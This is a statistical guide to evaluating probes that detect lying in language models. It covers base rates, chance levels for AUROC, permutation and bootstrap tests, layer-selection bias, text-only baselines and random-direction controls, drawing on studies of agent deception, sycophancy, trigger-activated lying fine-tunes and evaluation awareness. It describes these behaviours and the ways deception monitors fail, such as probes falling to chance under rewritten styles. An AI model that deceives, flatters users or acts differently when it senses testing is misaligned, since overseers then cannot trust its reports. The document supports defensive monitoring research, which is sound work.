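*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents under pressure while they carry out tasks, reports false alarms per turn but catches per run. A turn is one step of a run, and the agents could take up to 60. The benchmark's probe for false claims has an AUROC of 0.979. At thresholds that flag 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns, it catches 18.9%, 56.8% and 100% of the 37 deceptive runs. In a run of 20 independent turns, a detector with no skill would raise at least one alarm 18%, 33% and 64% of the time at those thresholds.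 So the 18.9% may be no better than chance, even though it is about 19 times the 1% false-alarm rate. The other two results still look better than chance, but by much less than a comparison with 2% and 5% would suggest. Scores within a run are probably correlated, which would lower the chance rates somewhat.

### What a flag is worth when lies are rare

Even a threshold that holds perfectly can produce mostly false alarms. The previous section's formula for precision is easier to use here as odds:

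$$\frac{\text{lies flagged}}{\text{honest answers flagged}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{catch rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}},$$

where $p$ is again the prevalence. The last fraction is 1 for a useless detector and 73.2 for one with the corrected catch rate of 73.2% and 1% false alarms. The table applies this to a million answers.

| | One lie per 1,000 answers | One lie per 10 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
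| Lies flagged | 732 | 73,200 |
| Honest answers flagged | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are lies | 6.8% | 89% |
| The same share if false alarms are really 3% | 2.4% | 73% |
| The same share for a useless detector | 0.1% | 10% |

At one lie per thousand answers, about 14 of every 15 flags are false. A flag still raises the chance that an answer is a lie from 0.1% to 6.8%, which may be enough to decide what a person should read first, but a single flag isn't enough to accuse a model of lying. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the dispute over the catch rate. The original 96% catch rate would have raised precision from 6.8% to 8.8%, while tripling the false alarms would cut it from 6.8% to 2.4%.

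The frequency of lies varies by model and situation. In *AgentDecept*, a language-model judge found deception in none of 472 runs by Claude Opus 5, 7 of 405 runs by GPT-6 Astra and about a quarter of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were designed to create pressure to deceive, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one honest answer in roughly 1,365, for half of the flags to be lies. By Gao's formula, certifying such a threshold with 95% confidence takes about 4,100 independent honest answers, twice as many as Al Zami and colleagues' Alpaca set contains. The calculation assumes that the detector still catches 73.2% of lies at the stricter threshold. It would almost certainly catch fewer, so the false-alarm rate would have to be lower still.

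## Ruling out luck and after-the-fact selection

A detector with no skill has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Its AUROC on any particular test set will be somewhat above or below that, and the difference can be larger when the test set is smaller. The reported AUROC can be even higher if researchers try many versions of a detector and report the best one.

### How far luck can carry an AUROC

Suppose a test set has $n_1$ lies and $n_2$ honest answers, ranked by score. AUROC depends only on the sum of the lies' ranks. If the detector has no skill, those ranks are a random draw from all the ranks, and their sum has a variance of $n_1 n_2 (n_1 + n_2 + 1)/12$. Dividing by the squared number of pairs, $(n_1 n_2)^2$, and taking the square root gives the standard error of the AUROC:

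$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}.$$

Al Zami and colleagues ran one test only on Llama replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. With these counts, the standard error for a useless detector is $\sqrt{191/104{,}832} = 0.043$. Such a detector scores within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, or between about 0.42 and 0.58, about 95% of the time. Their three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, about five standard errors above 0.5. Luck in the draw of test answers doesn't explain scores that high, though other factors might.

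The size of the smaller class limits the precision. With 78 lies and unlimited honest answers, the standard error would fall only to 0.033. With ten lies, the upper limit would stay at 0.68 or higher however many honest answers were added. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent and that the detector has no skill, so it doesn't give the error bar for a good detector.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers to decode what people were doing or perceiving from small sets of brain recordings. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 datasets of pure noise, split each into two arbitrary classes and trained three common types of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 samples, the classifiers could reach 70% accuracy even though there was nothing to learn. Changing the number of cross-validation folds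 or repeating the procedure 20 times made almost no difference. Real recordings taken just before a stimulus, when there was nothing to decode yet, gave similar results.

A published table lists the accuracy a classifier has to exceed to beat chance at the 5% significance level. For two equal classes, it is 70% with 20 samples, 58% with 100 and 53.6% with 500. For the same sample sizes, the formula above gives similar one-sided AUROC limits of 0.72, 0.60 and 0.54.

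Two classes can differ even when a classifier's accuracy doesn't exceed such a limit. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) found in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* that testing a classifier's accuracy against chance can miss differences that a conventional statistical test would find.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test handles cases the formula doesn't cover, because it repeats whatever the researchers did on data where the labels mean nothing.

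1. Compute the AUROC with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the answers, keeping the number of lies the same.
3. Repeat every step that used those labels, including any training and any choice of layer, and record the new AUROC.
4. Do this $K$ times and count the shuffles, $c$, that match or beat the real score. The p-value is $(c+1)/(K+1)$.

The added 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

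How much to repeat in step 3 depends on the detector. A zero-shot direction or a probe trained on separate data doesn't depend on the test labels, so shuffling those labels is enough. When cross-validation uses the same answers for training and testing, researchers have to retrain the probe on every shuffle. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed whether a model's code would pass its tests. They shuffled the labels but kept the fitted scores. They list this as one of their errors and make no significance claims from the result.

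A small p-value means only that the scores and labels are related. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested a probe for cases where a model replaces a fact in a passage with one it remembers. The probe's best AUROC on one set of claims was 0.98, and none of 2,000 shuffles matched it, giving a p-value of 0.0005. But random directions reached 0.91 on the same claims at the same layer.

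### Paired bootstrap intervals

To compare two detectors, researchers usually use a bootstrap, which imitates collecting a new test set by redrawing answers from the old one. For the 190 identical denials it works like this:

1. Draw 78 lies at random from the 78, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw 112 honest answers the same way.
2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this resample and subtract one from the other.
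3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the central 95% of the differences.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference probably doesn't depend on which answers happened to be in the test set.

Using the same resample for both detectors matters because some resamples are easier than others for both. On the same denials, the knowledge direction of Al Zami and colleagues scored 0.793, with an interval from 0.728 to 0.852, and their logistic-regression probe scored 0.779. The interval for the difference ran from -0.018 to 0.044, half as wide as the interval for the knowledge direction alone. It includes zero, so neither detector is clearly better.

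Adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.787. The paired interval for this gain was 0.037 to 0.098. The separate intervals for the two AUROCs probably extend about 0.06 either way and so overlap, which means that someone comparing only those might have dismissed a real improvement.

These intervals account only for variation in which test answers were chosen. Al Zami and colleagues held the detectors fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation from rebuilding a direction with new role-plays. They also leave out the variation from testing on another dataset.

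### Keeping related answers together

Answers that share a question, prompt or conversation tend to get similar scores. Treating them as independent makes a test set look bigger than it is. If the 190 denials had come in groups of five near-copies, there would be only about 16 independent lies and 22 honest answers. The standard error would then be 0.096, and the range of scores expected from luck would extend to 0.69 instead of 0.58.

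Researchers can fix this by resampling whole groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answers are correct, resamples questions instead of individual answers and includes every answer to each question drawn. A question drawn twice has to count twice. Miglani and colleagues' code merged repeated draws, so they don't treat its output as valid intervals. In a permutation test, researchers can shuffle labels within questions if each question has both lies and honest answers. If all the answers to a question share a label, researchers have to shuffle labels between questions and give every answer to a question the same new label.

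A different error occurs when related answers are divided between the training and test sets, because the probe can then score well by recognising the question. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, this error helped inflate the results of an earlier paper on the same model, which used a random split that put examples built from the same source item in both sets. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) names two published detectors whose code splits the data by answer rather than by question. It also notes that the two methods give nearly the same training and test sizes, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which one the researchers used.

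Random splits are especially likely to distort results for deception probes because researchers often train these probes on pairs of examples that differ only in the prompt. A random split can put one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. In Yen's data, many test examples therefore had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. The probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, and rose to 0.56 once Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split.

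Ungrouped splits don't always distort results. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in a model's reasoning, found that grouped and ungrouped splits agreed to within 0.003 AUROC on all five models. But the only way to know is to run the grouped version, which takes almost no extra effort.

### Choosing the best layer and the better sign

A model has many layers, and a researcher can compute a probe's score at each one. If there are $k$ independent layers and the probe has no skill at any of them, the probability that at least one exceeds the upper 2.5% limit is

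$$1 - 0.975^k.$$

For the 16 layers that Al Zami and colleagues swept, this is 33%. For all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, it is 87%.

Choosing a direction's sign after seeing the results makes this worse, because reversing the direction turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. The score can then never fall below 0.5, and a layer can look good by chance if its original AUROC is well above or well below 0.5. The table applies this to a test with 78 lies and 112 honest answers, using a normal approximation.

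| What the researcher chooses after seeing the scores | Chance of reporting more than 0.58 | Median reported AUROC | AUROC exceeded in 1 study in 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.5% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Sign | 5% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Best of 16 layers | 33% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Best of 16 layers, and sign | 56% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Best of 80 layers | 87% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Best of 80 layers, and sign | 98% | 0.61 | 0.65 |

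These are upper bounds because neighbouring layers carry similar information, so their scores are correlated. Noël estimated that the 15 models in one published study had between 4 and 44.5 effectively independent layers. With those numbers, the formula above gives a chance of between 10% and 68%, depending on the model, that at least one layer scores well by luck.

So on a test of this size, layer selection is a reason to doubt a score of 0.60 but little reason to doubt one of 0.79. Strong signals also tend to be strong at many layers. For concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose the layer on one held-out split and reported the score on another. The layer it used scored within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer for every model and concept.

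The evidence is less clear in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which probes whether models can tell a test from real use. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, the best layer scored 0.81, but the average over 47 layers was only 0.51. The paper interprets such a gap as a signal confined to a few layers. With 50 examples per class and 47 independent layers, the best layer would score above 0.69 by luck in only one study in 40, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the 0.81 unless the test set was very small. Still, an average near 0.5 means that some other layers scored below 0.5, and a researcher who had to choose the layer and the sign in advance might have done much worse.

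The simplest remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, keeping pairs together. Al Zami and colleagues fixed the middle layer in advance and marked any layer they picked afterward as post hoc. On Qwen2.5-72B, their persona direction averaged 0.453 across datasets at the middle layer and 0.852 at a later layer they chose after seeing the results. The higher score is a reason to test that layer on new data, but not an estimate of how well the direction will do there.

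If the test scores have already guided the choice of layer, a permutation test can account for it. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, recording the highest AUROC across all layers after each shuffle, and compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between layers, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate how many layers are independent. Yen did this over 21 layers. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a brain-decoding study, applies the same correction with 1,000 shuffles. If the probe's sign was not fixed in advance either, the researcher uses the largest distance from 0.5 instead of the highest AUROC.

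A Holm correction is another option when there is a p-value for every layer. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers, the next smallest by one less, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. When Yen compared the probe with random directions, layer 18 had a p-value of 0.046 before correction and 0.93 after.

### A scaling claim that survived the correction

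Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A larger model usually has more layers, so its best layer has more chances to score well by luck, which could make larger models appear to have a stronger signal. Noël (August 2026) checked a published finding by Chaudhary and colleagues that evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, increased with model size across 15 models. Chaudhary and colleagues had scored each model by the largest distance from 0.5 across its layers, whether above or below.

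Noël estimated how high each model would score on this measure from layer selection alone and subtracted that from its published score. Selection accounted for a median of 30% of the published score. The correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the amount due to selection hardly grew with size, so layer selection doesn't explain the trend. Noël didn't have the data to check whether meaningless directions would produce the same trend.

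### Prompts and unrecorded choices

Researchers have far more freedom in wording the contrasting prompts than in choosing the layer. Noël wrote six prompts telling a model that it was being evaluated and six telling it that it was in ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from -0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, so a researcher who tried several and kept one could have reported either trend.

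Sampling luck doesn't explain this. When Noël split the test items in half, the prompt pairs that gave steep slopes on one half tended to do so on the other, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set, where 1 is perfect. More test items would therefore make each prompt's result more precise but wouldn't help decide which prompt to trust. Noël estimated the reliability of the models' ranking under a single prompt pair at 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompt pairs to 0.541.

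Published descriptions of a method can omit choices that affect its scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of one pipeline, all consistent with its published description. They differed in details such as which layers counted towards the maximum, whether to drop whitespace tokens, and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, the largest single share and more than ten times the share due to the model being measured. A difference between two studies' scores may therefore come entirely from such details, even if nobody picked a version for its result, and readers can't correct for choices that nobody recorded.

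In a small example of after-the-fact selection, an early version of Noël's own paper recommended leaving out the first and last layers because doing so had improved the outcome. On prompts not used to choose this rule, its estimated effect on reliability ranged from -0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

### Gains of 0.032 and 0.108

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B to measure how much each design choice matters, varying the pair of honest and deceptive system prompts, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, although they tried only three (layers 20, 25 and 31). On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. A paper that reports one probe without saying how many prompts were tried therefore leaves out information about the choice that matters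 most.

They then asked how much a better prompt could help. The default probe averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets, and they compared it with two kinds of selection:

- They picked the probe with the best average on 150 validation examples that they never used for testing. It scored 0.721, a gain of 0.032.
- For each dataset, they ran every probe built for a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and reported the winner. The winners averaged 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

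The 0.032 is a fair estimate of the gain from choosing one probe in advance for these datasets. The estimate is less reliable for kinds of deception outside the collection, because three of the ten datasets supplied the validation examples.

The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the best probe for each dataset was picked using the answers, which nobody monitoring a model has. Part of the gain must be luck, since the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to overstate that probe's skill. Natarajan and colleagues call it an oracle result and checked how stable the winners were. They chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% expected by chance, so much of the ordering is real. Measuring the size of the gain would require comparing the chosen probe's AUROC on the second half with the default's.

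Stability also varied between datasets. On one where a model repeats a lie after being challenged, the winning probe raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.727, but the rankings on the two halves were barely correlated (0.20). The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on a dataset of lies about known facts, where the same probe won in nine of ten splits. The default probe was inverted on that dataset, and reversing its sign after seeing the result would have given 0.626, so choosing the sign could account for more than three quarters of the gain.

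Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether knowing the type of deception beforehand is enough. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types and used the probe built for that type, without using the scores to choose it. It beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 datasets, and 16 coin flips would give 12 or more heads about 4% of the time. This supports matching a probe to a known threat, at least where a model has been told to deceive in that way, but it doesn't show that the gain would be 0.108.

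## Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text

A detector can pass every test for luck and selection while detecting only differences in wording. A model's activations encode the text it has just processed, so if the lies in a dataset tend to use certain words, the activations for lies will differ from those for honest answers. A probe can learn that difference, score well on new answers from the same source and get a tiny p-value in a permutation test. To check whether the activations add anything beyond the text, researchers train a second classifier on the text alone and measure how far the probe outperforms it.

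### Building the text baselines

The text classifier should get all the text that could have influenced the activations: the system prompt, the conversation and the answer, up to the token where the probe reads the activations. In the role-play dataset of von Klinski and colleagues, for example, the system prompt determines every label, and a classifier trained only on the answers would not reveal this.

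Researchers can then train several classifiers on the same labels and splits as the probe:

1. Word counts. Logistic regression learns one weight for each word. The usual method is TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which makes rare words count for more.
2. Surface features. Logistic regression uses properties such as length, negations, hedging words, punctuation and formatting.
3. Sentence embeddings. A separate language model turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and logistic regression uses that vector.

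In its basic form, TF-IDF gives word $w$ in text $d$ the value

$$\text{count}(w, d) \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts in the training set and $N_w$ is the number that contain $w$. In a set of 1,000 answers, a word that appears in all of them gets a value of 0, while a word that appears in only ten gets 4.6 for each occurrence.

The number to report is the probe's score minus the score of the strongest text classifier, with a paired bootstrap interval. Testing only one text classifier isn't enough, because each misses cues that others catch. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) studied TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. They removed the pairs that classifiers using sentence embeddings separated most easily. On the remaining 476 pairs, six simple surface features still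 separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.603.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* follows this procedure for a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a question or make up a wrong answer. The probe uses activations from just before the model starts its answer, so the four baselines see only the question. One uses TF-IDF and another uses numerical features of the question. The other two also get the question's subject area, and one of them also gets the author's category for how hard the question should be. The paper credits the probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline, measured on the same five folds.

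The probe was more accurate than the strongest baseline by 16.3 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between folds. For a probe predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the margin was between -2.5 and +3.0 points, depending on which questions were included. So the activations seem to add information about refusals in two of the models, but little about correctness in Qwen.

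Small positive margins need some caution because the paper compares the probe's best result over 29 layers with the best of only four baselines. Even without any signal in the activations, the expected margin is slightly above zero. Choosing both the layer and the baseline on validation data would avoid this bias.

### The denial rule, worked by hand

On the knowledge-denial dataset, a very strong text baseline needs no training at all. Al Zami and colleagues counted the Llama replies that deny knowing the answer. They found 125 denials among the 139 lies and 135 among the 2,000 honest answers. The denial rule gives each denial a score of 1 and every other reply a score of 0. There are 139 × 2,000 = 278,000 pairs of a lie and an honest answer:

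- In 125 × 1,865 = 233,125 pairs, only the lie is a denial, so the lie wins.
- In 125 × 135 = 16,875 pairs, both are denials and tie.
- In 14 × 1,865 = 26,110 pairs, neither is a denial and they tie.
- In 14 × 135 = 1,890 pairs, only the honest answer is a denial, so the lie loses.

Counting ties as half gives 254,617.5 wins, and dividing by 278,000 gives an AUROC of 0.916. A shortcut is to compute balanced accuracy, which equals AUROC for a yes/no rule:

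$$\frac{125/139 + 1865/2000}{2} = \frac{0.899 + 0.9325}{2} = 0.916.$$

The full dataset is also a poor test of whether a detector can tell a false denial from a true one, because only 16,875 pairs, or 6%, pair a false denial with a true one. The denial rule scores these pairs as ties. A detector that followed the rule but also ranked every false denial above every true one would raise the AUROC only from 0.916 to 0.946.

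### Replies that all use the same words

Al Zami and colleagues dealt with this by testing on subsets where the wording can't help. One contains every reply that denies knowledge, and a stricter one contains only the 190 identical denials from the previous section. Any classifier that sees only the reply gives all 190 the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The table shows how several detectors did at Llama's middle layer.

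| Detector | All replies (139 lies, 2,000 honest) | All denials (125 lies, 135 honest) | Identical denials (78 lies, 112 honest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial rule | 0.916 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction from characters who deny knowledge | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.712 |
| Persona direction | 0.912 | 0.670 | 0.721 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.936 | 0.593 | 0.779 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.865 | 0.728 | 0.793 |

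The direction from characters who deny knowledge is the clearest case of a detector that responds to wording. At the Alpaca threshold, it flags 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it mostly detects denials. Its balanced accuracy on the full dataset is still high, at 0.910, because it flags almost none of the honest answers that claim knowledge. On Mistral, the same kind of direction flags 99.8% of honest denials.

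The logistic-regression probe beats the denial rule by 0.02 on the full dataset, but its AUROC drops to 0.593 on the denials. Like the other detectors, it does better on the identical denials. This may be because differences in phrasing make the scores vary for reasons unrelated to lying, although the two subsets also contain different questions.

Another way to control for wording is to change the detector instead of the test set. Al Zami and colleagues wrote scripted denials and scripted assertions into the model's replies, and used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a wording direction. They then removed the part of the knowledge direction that pointed along it. On the full dataset, the knowledge direction's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349, so its original score depended on wording. On the identical denials, it barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.792.

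The scores on identical denials still don't prove that a detector can tell what the model knows, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the activations over a reply carry information about the question. If the model knows more about some topics than others, a detector could score well by recognising the topic. Training a text classifier on the questions in the subset would measure how much this helps. A detector also has to beat random directions, which score high on this subset, with the top of their band at 0.733.

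A text classifier can also check the examples that define a direction. For the knowledge direction, one could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with 95% accuracy. Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from more closely matched questions, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 86%. The new direction was almost parallel to the old one (cosine 0.99), but 86% is still high enough that both could reflect the form of the questions.

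Results on the other models vary. For Mistral, 494 lies and 729 honest answers have identical wording, and on these the knowledge direction scores 0.840 and the logistic-regression probe 0.766. On a similar subset for Qwen, they score only 0.602 and 0.543. For Gemma, Al Zami and colleagues could match only the opening sentence and had just 34 lies, too few to support a conclusion.

### Datasets where words nearly match the probe

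Text classifiers do nearly as well as probes at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) generated conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. The model under test then gives in or keeps its position. For each model and type of sycophancy, they used 500 examples of each outcome and balanced the average length of the conversations. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the conversation and a TF-IDF classifier on the final reply.

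| Model and type of sycophancy | Probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

A classifier can predict the label from the text because a model that gives in tends to use phrases such as "You are absolutely right". The scores are averages over five random splits with only about 100 test conversations each, so the two Gemma differences are hard to distinguish from zero.

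The larger differences on Llama are not enough to support Baez and colleagues' inference that the activations contain at least some structure that the text doesn't. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so the evidence for each label was in the text. The TF-IDF classifier used only the final reply and ignored word order, while the probe's activations reflected the whole conversation. The 0.08 difference could therefore come from text that the classifier wasn't given or couldn't use.

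TruthfulQA leaks its labels through even simpler features. Namjoo and colleagues took 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and described every answer by six features:

- the number of negations
- whether it opens with a negation
- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how often it repeats words

Without seeing the questions, a logistic regression on these features had an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. Both answers to a question stayed in the same fold. Negation mattered most, and leaving out both negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592. This makes sense for a benchmark about misconceptions, where the true answer is often some form of "No, that's a myth." On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of made-up answers, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones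 2.3. On BoolQ and PIQA, the features were close to chance (0.525 and 0.509).

Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether probes use the leakage in a dataset, since its presence doesn't prove that they do. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers with the usual cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, contained more hedging and opened with a negation. They then trained logistic regressions on vectors from nine language models, which is essentially how researchers train probes. Guessing at random would pick the true answer half the time.

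The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, compared with 63.4% of a second set, for which the language model was told to write naturally and not to shape the answers for or against the cues. Namjoo and colleagues then repeatedly removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the six cues, until the surface classifier's AUROC fell to 0.528. Training on the remaining 476 pairs raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on reversed pairs to 45.0%. Training on random sets of 476 pairs gave an average of 24.2%, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that some probes trained on TruthfulQA rely on these cues, though the Llama classifier was still no better than chance on the reversed pairs after the cleaning.

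### Another model's activations as a text baseline

Researchers can use a much stronger text baseline when the model being tested for lying is fine-tuned. They can run the original model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts and apply the same detection method to the original model's activations. The original model processes the same words and can represent their meaning and order, but it lacks the training that taught the fine-tuned model to lie. If a detector works equally well on both models' activations, the text is enough to explain its score.

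Al Zami and colleagues applied this control to two kinds of fine-tuned Llama model. One, Gender-Secret, has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 on the original model's, so the fine-tuned model's activations seem to contain extra information. The other kind lies when a trigger, such as a particular greeting, appears in the conversation. The direction scored 0.943 on this model and 0.937 on the original, so the 0.943 is no evidence that the direction has access to the lying model's internal state.

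The Gender-Secret result is less secure than the difference of 0.23 suggests. Al Zami and colleagues note that its lies and honest answers also differ in topic. The extra signal also didn't appear on the Gender-Secret version of Mistral, where the direction scored 0.440 on the fine-tuned model and 0.497 on the original.

### Training and testing on different kinds of text

A text classifier that does well on familiar data may fail on new data because its cues no longer apply, so comparing it with a probe on a new dataset can give a different result. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples and removed those that a word-count classifier could label too easily from words such as "minor" or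 "trivial". They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records and real conversations.

The text baselines included language models fine-tuned on the same labelled synthetic examples as the probes. The best probes had a higher average AUROC than a fine-tuned 1B-parameter model and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but a lower one than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. This is a good result for a method that uses so little compute, and it suggests that activations can help a small classifier generalise. It doesn't show that the probes detected anything that a reader couldn't find in the text, because whether a conversation is high-stakes is a property of the text.

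Changing the writing style tests more directly whether a probe depends on the wording in its training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on unaltered data, but their performance fell sharply under eight changes of style. PaperNotes' machine-written summary of the paper (2026) lists styles such as pirate speech, Shakespearean English and slang, and gives average AUROCs of 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485, about chance, for the 27B model.

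Kumar then added examples in some of the styles to the training data. On styles the probes still had not been trained on, the average AUROC rose to between 0.979 and 0.983. This suggests that the original training data was too narrow and that the activations contain a signal that works across styles. It is less clear what the signal represents because, according to PaperNotes, the contrast between honest and deceptive examples came from system prompts, so a probe could succeed in every style by detecting the instruction to deceive. A text classifier given the same prompts and the same mixture of styles would show how much of the recovery the text can explain.

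The topic of a text can distort a probe's scores in a similar way. Apollo Research, which developed the Goldowsky-Dill probe, found that the probe fires far less on Alpaca answers unrelated to deception. Apollo concluded that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deceptive text.

### When the margin over the text is misleading

Crediting a probe only with its margin over the strongest text baseline is a sensible default when both are trained on the same data, but it can overstate or understate what the probe adds.

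A probe that only ties with the text classifier may still have learned more than the wording. If the text classifier already scores 0.97, as in one of the sycophancy datasets, even a perfect probe can beat it by only 0.03. Two classifiers can also reach the same AUROC while making different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations their probe was least sure about to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination often beat both methods, even when the language model alone was worse than the probe. A useful check after a tie is therefore to train a classifier on the text score and the probe score together. If it clearly beats the text score alone on new data, the activations add something that this text classifier missed.

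Losing to a text classifier means even less if only the text classifier has seen labels from the test dataset. The Llama probe that Baez and colleagues trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.61 on opinion sycophancy, far below the 0.84 of a TF-IDF classifier trained on opinion sycophancy. A fair comparison would train the text classifier on factual sycophancy too. Noël pointed out that the same applies to zero-shot directions. Even the denial rule comes from someone noticing what the lies in one dataset have in common. Losing to such a baseline shows that the dataset leaks its labels through the text, but doesn't show what the direction measures. In practice, someone who already has labels from the setting they want to monitor may still be better off with the text classifier.

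A large margin over a weak baseline also proves little. "Sydney is larger than Canberra" and "Canberra is larger than Sydney" contain the same words, so a TF-IDF classifier must give them the same score. A probe that separates them uses information that word counts don't contain, but anyone who knows the two cities could also separate them from the text. On TruthfulQA, a classifier using the six surface features reached 68.9% accuracy. According to Namjoo and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model that was given only the answer choices, and it reached 83%. A probe with 75% accuracy would beat the surface-feature classifier but not the fine-tuned model.

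The fine-tuned language model may get part of its score from knowledge of which answers are true, rather than from leakage through style. How strong the baseline must be therefore depends on the claim. Beating TF-IDF and the surface features is reasonable evidence that a probe does more than recognise vocabulary and length. Researchers who claim that a probe detects lies no reader could find in the transcript also have to compare it with the best readers available, including language models used as judges.

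## Comparing the probe with random and meaningless directions

On the 190 identical denials from Llama, the main persona directions of Al Zami and colleagues scored between 0.71 and 0.72, which neither wording nor luck can explain. But the lies and the honest denials were responses to different questions, so many directions unrelated to lying might separate them just as well. Researchers can test this by scoring the same answers with directions that have no meaning.

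### The random-direction band

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random unit vector. The usual way is to draw one normally distributed number for each entry of the activation vector and divide the result by its length, which makes every direction equally likely.
2. Score every test answer by its dot product with this vector, at the same layer and over the same tokens as the detector.
3. Compute the AUROC.
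4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the central 95% of the AUROCs.

This range is the random-direction band. A detector clears the band if it scores above the upper edge, the 97.5th percentile. Al Zami and colleagues require a margin of at least 0.01 above that edge, because a new set of 1,000 draws can move it by about that much.

The average AUROC of the random directions is uninformative because its expected value is 0.5 on any dataset, even one whose classes are very easy to separate. A direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, and their AUROCs add up to 1. The spread of the AUROCs does depend on the data. If the classes don't differ, the spread comes only from sampling error, but if they differ a lot, the AUROCs can range from near 0 to near 1.

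### Why an arbitrary direction can separate two classes

Noël gives an approximation for how well a random direction does. Applied to lies, it needs these quantities:

- $d$ is the number of entries in an activation vector.
- $u$ is a random unit vector.
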